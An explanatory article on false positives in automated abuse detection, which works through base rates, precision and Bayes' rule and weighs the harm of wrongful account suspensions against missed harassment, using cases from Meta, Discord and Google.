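# False positives in automated abuse detection and how human review can limit them

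## What abuse detectors do and how their mistakes are counted

Automated abuse detection is the use of software to find harassment, threats, hate speech and similar conduct on online services. Social networks, chat and gaming platforms, forums and newspaper comment sections rely on it because their users post far more than any staff could read. On Facebook and Instagram alone, people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The system's main program is a classifier, or detector, which scores how likely a message or account is to be abusive. Depending on the score, the service may hide the message, pass the case to a human reviewer or suspend the account. Detectors miss some abuse, and they also mark some innocent messages and users as abusive, an error called a false positive. False positives matter more than their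 low rate suggests because innocent users vastly outnumber abusive ones.

### From a message to a suspension

Suppose someone posts "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" to a flatmate. ToxicBERT, an openly available classifier, flags this sentence as toxic and threatening. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) use the example to show how a detector goes wrong in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*.

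A service finds a message like this through a user's report or an automatic scan. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of moderation on fourteen platforms, describes two ways of handling reports. A service may delete a post once enough users have complained, or pass it to moderators to check.

In an automatic scan, the classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the service compares it with a threshold above which the system acts. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives an example with two thresholds, in which the system automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99, the review band, for a person to check. Crossing the lower threshold produces a flag, which marks a case as suspected but unconfirmed abuse. If the dishes message scored 0.93, a reviewer would read it and probably leave it up, but at 0.995 the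 system would remove it before anyone read it.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes how removing a message can lead to further penalties on Facebook and Instagram. A removal may add a strike to the account, depending on the violation's severity and context. The first strike usually brings a warning. Later strikes restrict features such as live broadcasting, and an account that passes a set number of strikes is permanently disabled. Facebook also suspends accounts for increasingly long periods before disabling them, but Instagram does not, so a user there can go from losing live video to losing the account. Strikes expire after a year, so one from a wrongful removal that the user never contested still counts towards further penalties until then.

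Meta can also disable an account after a single violation if it is egregious enough, such as content that poses a genuine risk of physical harm. Meta decides these cases individually. Still, misreading a joke like the dishes message is the kind of mistake that should worry a designer most, because a user can face a harsher penalty for a supposed death threat than for a supposed insult.

### The kinds of detector

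The simplest abuse detectors are word lists. The software flags any text that contains a banned term, which takes little computation and makes its decisions easy to explain, but it ignores meaning. Moderators call the classic failure the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose name contains an obscenity, and TSPA adds the French town of Bitche as another example. Singhal and colleagues say keyword methods have high false positive rates mostly because they ignore context. In March 2021 Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". The exact fault never became public, but the episode shows how many people one bad rule can affect when software applies it to everybody. Meta still keeps a list of prohibited slurs, and the Oversight Board judged a post against it in June 2026.

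Other systems match new uploads against material that moderators already know to be harmful. The usual technique for images and video is perceptual hashing, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint of its main visual features, so that a slightly altered copy still matches. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up a shared database of these fingerprints for terrorist content. Matching works well for material that circulates unchanged, but much less well for harassment, because people mostly write new messages for each target.

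Matching on similarity also produces false positives, as the chat service Discord found in 2026. Windows Central reported a user's claim that Discord's system mistook any square grid, including chessboards and Minecraft inventories, for malicious content. Discord had planned for matching errors. In a statement quoted by GMX, it said that a member of staff always reviews such matches before it acts, and that the system should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. Instead, a bug banned the accounts and kept the bans in place after staff had cleared the users. It affected around 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards.

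Trained toxicity classifiers learn which patterns of text go with which labels from a large number of comments labelled by people. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free to websites and researchers since 2017. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn against reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of abuse. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, so they are not calibrated. If they were, about 80% of comments scored 0.8 would be abusive. Perspective also rates each text without information about who sent it, to whom, or what came before. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored the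 sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Jigsaw's Perspective once handled 500 million requests a day. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. It is still running in early December 2026, but nobody should build on it now. Hartmann and colleagues find the obvious replacements inadequate. Detoxify, the most used open alternative and the project behind ToxicBERT, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, and the model behind it may change under the same name. Such a change is a practical danger for anyone who uses a fixed threshold. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

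The newest abuse detectors are language models that apply a written policy. The operator gives the model a rule and a message, and the model judges whether the message breaks the rule. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are freely downloadable models for this purpose. An operator can change the rule by editing a paragraph, whereas a toxicity classifier would need new labels and new training. But Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as abuse, and that operators track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions. Small operators are also moving toward language models. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the Discourse forum software discuss replacing Perspective with general language models.

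By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). For some kinds of violation, the company aimed to reach 90% or more by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, while some employees warned that the change was coming too fast and with too little oversight. Both could be right, because the models could do better on average across all violations but worse on harassment, which depends heavily on context.

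### Counting the mistakes

The results of any detector fall into the same four categories. For example, a service might have 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom harass other people, and a detector that judges every account once. This example assumes that somebody knows the truth about each user, which is a simplification because human labellers often disagree.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
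| Harassers | 900 true positives | 100 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Innocent users | 990 false positives | 98,010 true negatives | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

A true positive is a harasser whom the detector flags, and a true negative is an innocent user whom it leaves alone. A false negative, or miss, is a harasser who gets through. Four rates follow from the counts:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all users who are harassers before any detector runs: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
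- Recall is the share of harassers whom the detector catches: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent users whom it wrongly flags: 990 out of 99,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged users who really are harassers: 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%.

The last two rates are easy to confuse, but the false positive rate is a share of all innocent users, while the other is a share of all flagged users. In this table, more than half of the flagged users are innocent, even though a false positive rate of 1% might seem to mean that 99% of them are guilty. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because this detector classifies 98.9% of users correctly, and one that never flagged anybody would classify about 99% correctly.

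Meta's reported error rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports* that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives enforcement precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The periods differ, but the figures are compatible because nearly all content is innocent, so even a large number of wrongful removals is a tiny fraction of everything posted. For example, 0.1% of a hundred billion items is a hundred million. A user who wants to know whether a removal was likely to be fair needs the precision figure, although it covers pieces of content rather than accounts and does not report harassment separately.

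### Judging a message and judging a person

The table counts users, but most detectors score messages, and a service cannot judge a user by adding up message scores. Someone who posts often gives a detector more chances to make a mistake, so a count of flags partly measures how much a person posts. A larger difficulty is that harassment is something one person does to another, often over time. Wang and colleagues give a common definition of cyberbullying as the use of electronic communication to intentionally harass, threaten, humiliate or target a person or group. The text of a message may show neither the intention nor the target. Friends may insult each other as banter, and even a friendly greeting may be harassment if it is the fortieth sent to someone who has asked the sender to stop.

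Instagram's guidelines, as of May 2024, allowed people to share hate speech in order to challenge it if they made that intent clear, so the same words could break the rules when posted by one account but not by another. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) similarly observe in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that some kinds of abuse can only be defined accurately with information about the author and the recipient.

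The account in the Oversight Board's decision shows how a service can miss threats when it reviews posts one at a time. Its owner had more than 70,000 Instagram followers and had published three posts against the same female journalist. One called her a "whore", and two showed her face with a bullseye over it. Meta's staff looked at these posts together only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, they removed the insult and added a strike. They identified the two threats only on a second review, and then disabled the account, which was close to the strike limit but had not reached it. The Board agreed with the ban and pointed out that a target who knew nobody at Meta would have had no recourse.

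Detectors tend to lack this context because their makers seldom supply it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 papers that present datasets for training abuse detectors. In 20 papers the instructions to labellers mentioned intent, in 15 the labellers received some context, and in 14 they had to identify the target. Only three papers did all of these. A stronger language model does not solve the problem by itself, because it cannot detect from a single message that thirty-nine others came before it. The service has to give the model the earlier messages, which means processing more of its users' private conversations.

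User reports catch some of the abuse that detectors miss, because the target of a campaign usually recognises it. Meta calls bullying "highly personal by nature" in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* and says that it relies on reports for this reason. Its prevalence estimate covers only bullying that a reader can recognise without deeper context, so the published base rate omits the cases that are hardest to detect automatically. But people also abuse reports. TSPA describes scammers who organise mass false reports against Instagram users in the hope of taking over their accounts or usernames. Because a report shows only that somebody objects, harassers can get people suspended from a service that acts on the number of reports alone.

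### Where a person can enter

A human reviewer can correct a detector's mistake before or after the penalty. Discord intended review to come before it. The system flags an upload, takes a reversible step such as pausing further uploads, and waits for a staff member to decide. An innocent user loses little this way, but if the flag was right and the service leaves the message up during the review, the delay harms the person targeted.

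Review after the penalty reverses that burden, because the system suspends first and a person looks only if the user appeals or the service checks its own work. In October 2026 Meta told Brazil's electoral court that people review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Even a quick correction can come too late. That same month, Meta's automated protections wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. Meta blamed a network security system rather than an abuse detector, but a wrongful suspension harms the user equally in either case.

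An appeal does not always reach a person. In March, Meta (2026) said that people would continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal was often more AI. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, and many of the commenters made the same complaint. They were self-selected, so their comments cannot establish how often this happens. Anyone who assesses such a system should find out whether a person or a model decides at each stage, since "review" may now mean that one model checks another.

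## How many flagged users are innocent

Most of the accounts in the review queue may belong to people who have done nothing wrong, whether a person or a model reviews them. In the earlier table, slightly more than half of the flagged users were innocent, assuming that one user in a hundred was a harasser. If harassers are rarer, the innocent share grows quickly, even with the same detector.

### The calculation in counts

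For example, a service might have 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.1% harass other people. Its detector checks every account once and flags 95% of the harassers (its recall) and 1% of the innocent users (its false positive rate).

- The service has 1,000 harassers and 999,000 innocent users.
- The detector flags 95% of the harassers, which is 950 people, and misses the other 50.
- It also flags 1% of the innocent users, which is 9,990 people.
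- That makes 10,940 flags, of which 950 are correct, so precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%.

If this service suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would suspend more than ten innocent people for every harasser. This would happen even though the detector classifies 99% of innocent users correctly, because the service has 999 innocent users for every harasser. The 1% of innocent users it flags by mistake therefore far outnumber the harassers it catches.

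A flag is still very informative. Before the detector ran, a user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a harasser, and a flag raises that chance 87-fold, to about 9%. That is a good reason for someone to review the account but a poor one for suspending it. The absence of a flag is less informative than it seems. Only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged users is a harasser, but a randomly chosen user was already 99.9% likely to be innocent.

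### The same calculation as a formula

Bayes' rule is the theorem that relates a conditional probability to its reverse. Here it starts from the chance that the detector flags a harasser, which a test can measure, and gives the chance that a flagged user is a harasser, which is what a moderator wants to know. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

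The numerator is the share of all users who are flagged harassers, and the denominator is the share of all users who are flagged, whether or not they are harassers. In the example, this gives 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7% again. The formula doesn't include the number of users, so a small forum has the same precision as a giant network with the same three rates, though it flags fewer innocent people.

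The rule is easier to use in odds, which compare harassers with innocent users instead of with everybody:

odds after a flag = odds before × (r ÷ f)

Before a flag, the odds that a user is a harasser are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio, r ÷ f, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harasser than an innocent user, and here it is 95. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 95 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.5, which is the same 8.7%. A flagged user is more likely guilty than innocent only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the number of innocent users per harasser, which here is 999.

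Odds make it simple to add a second piece of evidence. Suppose another detector with the same two rates also flags the account, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. The odds rise by another factor of 95, to 9,025 to 999, and precision rises to 90%. Requiring both flags lowers recall, since both detectors would flag only about 90% of harassers. However, detectors' mistakes are rarely unrelated. ToxicBERT was trained on the same Jigsaw data that shaped how Perspective scores toxicity, so a harmless sentence that one of them wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by the other too. In that case, the second flag raises the odds by much less than a factor of 95.

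### How low the error rate has to be

A designer often starts from the other end, with a target for precision (p), and asks what false positive rate would meet it. Rearranging the formula gives:

f = (b × r × (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − b) × p)

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only about 0.0106% of innocent users, or 1 in 9,500. For its 950 correct flags to make up 90% of the total, it could wrongly flag only about 106 of the 999,000 innocent users, about 95 times fewer than it does now. Even for half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 innocent user in 1,050.

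Better recall would hardly raise precision. A detector that caught every harasser, with the false positive rate still at 1%, would have a precision of 9.1% instead of 8.7%. Lowering the false positive rate can help much more, because recall can't go above 100%, whereas the false positive rate can fall tenfold or a thousandfold. A detector that caught only half of the harassers but wrongly flagged just 1 innocent user in 10,000 would have a precision of 83%.

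This table gives precision at 95% recall for different base rates and false positive rates.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

Each tenfold fall in the base rate cancels a tenfold improvement in the detector. A precision figure therefore means little unless the base rate is given with it. The detector from the running example would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the cases are abusive. A vendor could honestly quote that figure to a service where the same detector would be wrong about eleven of every twelve users it flagged.

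The base rate is also the number a service is least likely to know. If its operators can say only that between 0.01% and 1% of their users are harassers, the precision of this detector could be anything from 0.9% to 49%. Checking a sample of the flagged accounts would give them a better estimate than calculating precision from a guessed base rate.

Platforms can raise the base rate of harassers among the accounts the detector judges by running it only on accounts that other users have reported. If one in ten of those accounts belongs to a harasser, precision would be 91%, provided the detector works equally well on them. The detector would then miss harassers whom nobody reports, and an organised campaign of false reports would lower the precision again.

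### The same problem in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described this problem for automated detectors some years before Facebook and Twitter existed. An intrusion detector is a program that monitors a computer system and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it.

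Axelsson illustrated the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson said the result surprised him too.

Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to an imagined office with a few dozen workstations that write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At the same false positive rate, lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces the genuine share only to 58%. Axelsson therefore concluded that false alarms limit such a system much more than missed intrusions do.

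Axelsson also considered a looser false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With the records grouped by tens into 100,000 events a day, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms daily alongside at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected that the security officer would soon stop paying attention.

The numbers in this scenario are assumptions, and Axelsson said that real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to find. He based the prediction about the officer on studies of people who run power stations and factories, because nobody had yet done such experiments in intrusion detection. The algebra doesn't depend on those numbers or studies, and it applies unchanged to harassment. The main difference is that Axelsson's false alarms waste the time of an officer, who can at least ignore them, while false alarms harm users when software suspends accounts by itself.

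*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* comes closer to moderation, because it treats hackers as a small share of a system's users. It points out that even with a good detector, a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. A moderation team faces the same choice with an 8.7% flag, which doesn't justify a suspension but shouldn't be ignored.

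### How mistakes add up over many messages

So far the detector has judged each account once, but a detector that scores messages can make a mistake on every one of them. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags only 1 innocent message in 10,000, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Someone who sends 1,000 innocent messages avoids a wrong flag only if the detector gets all 1,000 right. If its errors are independent, meaning that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of that is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 90.5%. The user therefore has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong flag. For n messages, the formula is:

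chance of at least one wrong flag = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At 100 messages the chance is 1%, and at 10,000 it is 63%.

If each of the 999,000 innocent users in the running example sent 1,000 messages, about 95,000 of them would receive a wrong flag. If one flag were enough for a suspension, at least 98% of the suspended users would be innocent, even if the detector caught all 1,000 harassers. To bring the risk per user back down to 1 in 9,500, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9.5 million innocent messages.

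In practice, though, errors on the same user's posts are correlated, because a toxicity classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time and people repeat themselves. Someone who greets friends with the same mock insult every evening will be wrongly flagged repeatedly. So will someone who often mentions being gay, if the detector shares the fault that Jigsaw found in early versions of Perspective. Other users may write for years without triggering the detector.

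Whether the detector's errors are independent affects who is wrongly flagged and how often. The 999 million innocent messages in the example produce about 99,900 wrong flags. If the errors are independent, those flags are spread over about 95,000 people, nearly all of whom get just one. If the errors instead all fall on users whose writing style misleads the detector, at ten flags each, only 9,990 people are affected, but each looks like a persistent offender.

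Rules that count strikes are vulnerable to clustered errors. If the service suspends people only after three flags, and errors are independent, an innocent user's risk over 1,000 messages drops from 9.5% to about 1 in 6,500, and only about 150 innocent people would lose their accounts. In the clustered case, all 9,990 would lose them. Three flags from one detector on three similar messages are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so a designer who treats them as independent will badly underestimate the number of wrongful suspensions.

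Mistakes also cluster in time, because all users share the same software. Twitter's "Memphis" suspensions and Discord's wrongful bans each came from a single fault. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, and that its rate of mistakes otherwise stayed steady. A quarterly average hides such an episode, but the people who handle appeals have to deal with all the resulting cases at once.

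### Meta's wrongful removals

Meta publishes error rates that can be compared with this arithmetic. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

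Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The total is about 53 million in three months, or more than half a million a day. That is less than 0.03% of at least two hundred billion items, so Meta could have claimed an even smaller share than 0.1%.

In the newest figures, for the end of June 2026, 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. This is a small change for Facebook and a larger one for Instagram, where the share of wrong removals fell from as much as 13% to about 8%.

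A precision of around 90% may seem surprising after the running example. A change that Meta made in January 2025, described in its *Human rights report* (2026), partly explains it. The company focused its automated systems on illegal and very serious violations, and began to rely on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It also set a much higher confidence threshold for taking anything down. Waiting for reports should raise the base rate among the cases Meta judges, and the higher threshold lowers the false positive rate. Both changes also let more abuse through.

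Social Media Today objected to Meta's results for the third quarter of 2025 on the grounds that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. This is a fair point about the number of mistakes but a weaker one about precision, which rises only if the removals Meta gave up were wrong more often than the ones it kept. The article also noted a 20% drop in the harassment Meta found before anyone reported it, and concluded that users were seeing more harassment. The drop alone can't establish that, because a company that waits for reports will find less by itself.

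Meta's precision figures are also a poor guide to harassment in particular, because they average over every kind of violation. Meta explains the difficulty in *False Positive Volume* (2025), which describes how it counts wrongful removals. On Facebook it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Meta therefore estimates precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies each kind's share of mistakes by its number of removals, and adds up the results.

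Harassment is a similarly small category. Meta removed 9.2 million pieces of it from Facebook in the third quarter of 2021, according to *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021). A service's overall precision can be high even when its precision in a small category is low. If a service removed 350 million pieces of content as spam with 92% precision, and 10 million as harassment with only 50% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%. These numbers are invented, and Meta's precision on harassment may be much better than 50%, but the published average is compatible with both possibilities.

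Even people who work with these measures can get them backwards. *Precision* (2025) explains that Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it acted on. But in the worked example on the same page, a precision of 98% to 99% means that 9,800 to 9,900 items in 10,000 were "incorrectly identified as violating". The page states this correctly a few paragraphs later.

### Why Meta's prevalence figure is not a base rate

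Applying Bayes' rule to Facebook requires a base rate, and Meta's figure for the prevalence of harassment looks like one. In the third quarter of 2021, the first for which Meta published it, prevalence was 0.14–0.15% on Facebook and 0.05–0.06% on Instagram. The most recent figure in the text of a Meta report is for early 2025, when prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, according to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

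Meta reported another increase on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. It attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. For the first half of 2026, Meta reported generally steady levels with two exceptions, neither of which was harassment.

Meta's prevalence of 0.07% to 0.08% measures something different from the 0.1% in the running example, although the numbers are close. Prevalence is a share of views, so 0.07% means that 7 out of every 10,000 views of content were views of harassment. Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, compared this to measuring pollution in the air. The company samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.

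Other companies define prevalence the same way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates the daily share of views that went to content violating a given policy. Views are a sensible unit for measuring how much abuse users encounter, but they can't be converted into a number of abusers.

Suppose a service with 1,000,000 users records 10 million views in a day, and 7,500 of them are views of harassment, a prevalence of 0.075%. If 7,500 people each sent one message that only its target read, 0.75% of users are harassers, and the detector from the running example would have a precision of 42%. If instead one person wrote a single cruel post that 7,500 people saw, there is one harasser among the million users, and practically every flag would be wrong.

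Prevalence also measures what remains after moderation. If Meta removes a threat before anybody sees it, the threat does not count toward prevalence, although its author should count toward the base rate. The figure also omits harassment that is recognizable only in context.

### From removed posts to disabled accounts

Meta's precision of 91% is for pieces of content, so the share of account bans that are mistakes could be much higher or much lower than 9%.

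The share of flagged users who are innocent could be higher than the share of removals that are wrong, because a few prolific offenders can account for most of the correct removals. For example, a service that bans people after a single violation might remove 100 posts, 91 of them correctly. If nine spammers wrote all 91 of those posts, and nine other people each wrote one of the posts removed by mistake, the service bans 18 accounts and half of those bans are wrong.

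It could be lower if the service bans people only after several violations. If a ban requires five strikes and each has a 9% chance of being a mistake, all five would be wrong in only about 6 cases in a million, assuming the errors are independent. But even one mistaken strike may make a ban unjust, if it pushes somebody over the limit. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a person whose jokes mislead the detector once will probably mislead it again.

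Some wrongful bans don't result from a wrong content decision. Discord's bug kept accounts banned after staff had reviewed and cleared the uploads, so a perfect precision score for content would not have revealed the problem. To find out how often its bans are wrong, a service has to sample banned accounts and examine the whole case behind each one.

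## What a wrong suspension costs compared with a missed harasser

A service that knows how often its bans are wrong still has to decide how many wrong bans it will accept to stop one harasser. In the running example, the detector flags 9,990 innocent people and misses 50 harassers, but the two mistakes don't do equal harm. Losing an account for an afternoon is a nuisance, though a wrong ban can also end somebody's business. A death threat that stays online for months can change how its target lives.

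### Putting both mistakes on one scale

To compare the two mistakes, multiply the number of each by its average cost and add the results:

expected harm = (wrong suspensions × cost of a wrong suspension) + (misses × cost of a miss)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters here, so we can count an average wrong suspension as 1 unit of harm and an average missed harasser as k units. If the service suspends everyone the detector flags, the expected harm is 9,990 + 50k. Most of it comes from the wrong suspensions unless a missed harasser does at least as much harm as about 200 of them (9,990 ÷ 50).

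A stricter detector, with a false positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of 50%, reverses this. It wrongly flags about 100 innocent users and misses 500 harassers, so the misses do more total harm if k is above one fifth. Whether false positives dominate the risk therefore depends on the detector, even on the same service with the same users.

The service has to compare the total harm of each option, including suspending nobody, to decide which detector to use. Neither figure, 200 or one fifth, is enough to make that decision.

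| | Wrong suspensions | Misses | Harm if k = 1 | Harm if k = 10 | Harm if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Strict detector | 100 | 500 | 600 | 5,100 | 25,100 |
| Loose detector | 9,990 | 50 | 10,040 | 10,490 | 12,490 |

The loose detector wrongly suspends 10.5 people for every harasser it stops, so it does better than no detector only if missing a harasser does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a wrong suspension (k > 10.5). Switching from the strict detector to the loose one catches 450 more harassers and wrongly suspends 9,890 more people, or about 22 for each extra harasser, so the loose detector does better than the strict one only if k is above about 22.

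A designer therefore doesn't need an exact value for k, which nobody has. The designer only has to decide whether letting a harasser carry on is worse than wrongly suspending 22 people. Most people would probably say it isn't if the harasser posts crude insults, but they could reasonably say it is if the harasser makes credible death threats.

An average can obscure the few harassers who do the most harm. If 999 of the 1,000 harassers each do 5 times the harm of a wrong suspension and the last one does 10,000 times as much, that one person raises the average from 5 to about 15. The loose detector is then better than no detector, although the strict one is still better than both. This calculation assumes that the detector is as likely to catch the worst harasser as any other, which may not be true.

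The formula also assumes that a suspension ends the harm, but a banned person can open a new account or move to another platform. If a suspension prevents only half of a harasser's future harm, k must reach 21 rather than 10.5 for the loose detector to be better than no detector.

### What wrongly suspended people lose

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal that had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged both accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. Constantin, citing the *New York Times*, writes that Meta denied her appeal a week later and told her that it would permanently delete her information and that she could not ask for another review. Her husband compared losing the accounts to someone shutting their shop overnight.

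Most people who lose an account don't have a large following, but they can still lose a lot. In public comments to the Oversight Board on its account-ban case, many users described losing networks of friends and business contacts, and harm to their social lives, mental health and finances. Some also lost their archives because they could not download what they had posted. Others opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, but still got no meaningful help. Meta then disabled some of those accounts because its rules forbid banned users from coming back.

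The stated reason for a ban can do as much damage as the ban. Many commenters said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over the same accusation after hackers had seized them. According to Constantin, she sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened. An organiser in her position can't explain to members why the group's page has vanished without repeating the accusation.

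This type of accusation can also reach the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026. The page doesn't give an error rate, but at that volume one mistake in a thousand would mean more than 120 wrong reports.

When one company runs many services, a mistake in one can spread to the others. In November 2026, the developer Ed Andersen tried to pay for fried chicken with an Android phone, and Google froze his payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports this case and that of another developer, Noah, whose whole Google account was disabled that weekend while he was trying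 to verify his identity. Google called Noah's suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts. Although that system doesn't detect harassment, losing a Google account for any reason can mean losing email, photos and the means to reset other passwords.

Google restored Noah's account within a day, after millions had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to fix the problem. Rodney had a newspaper's help. Cases like these reach the public because the people in them have an audience, so they probably overstate the income a typical user loses and understate how long a typical user waits. The comments to the Oversight Board are also self-selected, and some of the commenters may have deserved their bans. These cases and comments show what kinds of loss occur, but not how common each kind is. The losses are also uneven, because detectors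 wrongly flag some groups more often than others.

Meta disputes that AI made things worse. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* raised. If so, the newer tools may make fewer mistakes, but each mistake would still do as much harm to the person banned.

The harm from a wrong suspension depends largely on how quickly someone reverses it. If the service in the running example restores 90% of wrongly suspended accounts so quickly that those users suffer only a tenth of the usual harm, the average harm from a wrong suspension falls from 1 to 0.19. If the service also keeps every correct suspension in place, the loose detector becomes better than no detector at a k of 2 instead of 10.5. A designer who can't improve the detector may therefore still be able to make its mistakes much less harmful.

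### Costs to the service and to bystanders

Wrong suspensions also hurt the service, mostly through their effect on people it never suspended. After Noah's post, many developers said they would keep Google's Gemini models away from their main accounts, and some suggested creating a throwaway account before trying a new model. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again. Google explained that users who break Gemini's rules normally get a warning first and then lose access only to Gemini. Many of these developers therefore feared a penalty that Google says it doesn't normally impose, but the company still lost their trust.

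Fear of a ban probably also changes what people write. Someone who sees a friend suspended over a joke may stop making jokes, or may avoid a subject that seems to trigger the detector. The size of this effect is hard to measure because posts that people decide not to write can't be counted. The formula leaves out this harm unless the designer adds it to the cost of a wrong suspension.

Harassment also silences people. The Oversight Board cites research in which 30% of the women journalists surveyed said they censored themselves because of online attacks, and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. Journalists are unusually exposed, so these figures shouldn't be applied to everyone who receives an insult. But a comparison of strict and lax moderation should count self-censorship under both.

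A company that looks only at its own costs is likely to misjudge the harm from both wrong suspensions and missed harassers, because most of it falls on the suspended user or the harasser's target. The company mainly notices either mistake when it becomes a scandal or a lawsuit.

### Threats that went unreviewed

The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision describes in detail how missed abuse can harm its target, in this case the journalist whose face an Instagram user had posted under a bullseye. One of the user's two threats also compared politicians to autocrats, and the other contained nothing intelligible except the threat. The Board read both as credible threats to shoot her and as encouragement for others to do so. Meta did not review either one promptly, which the Board said exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period".

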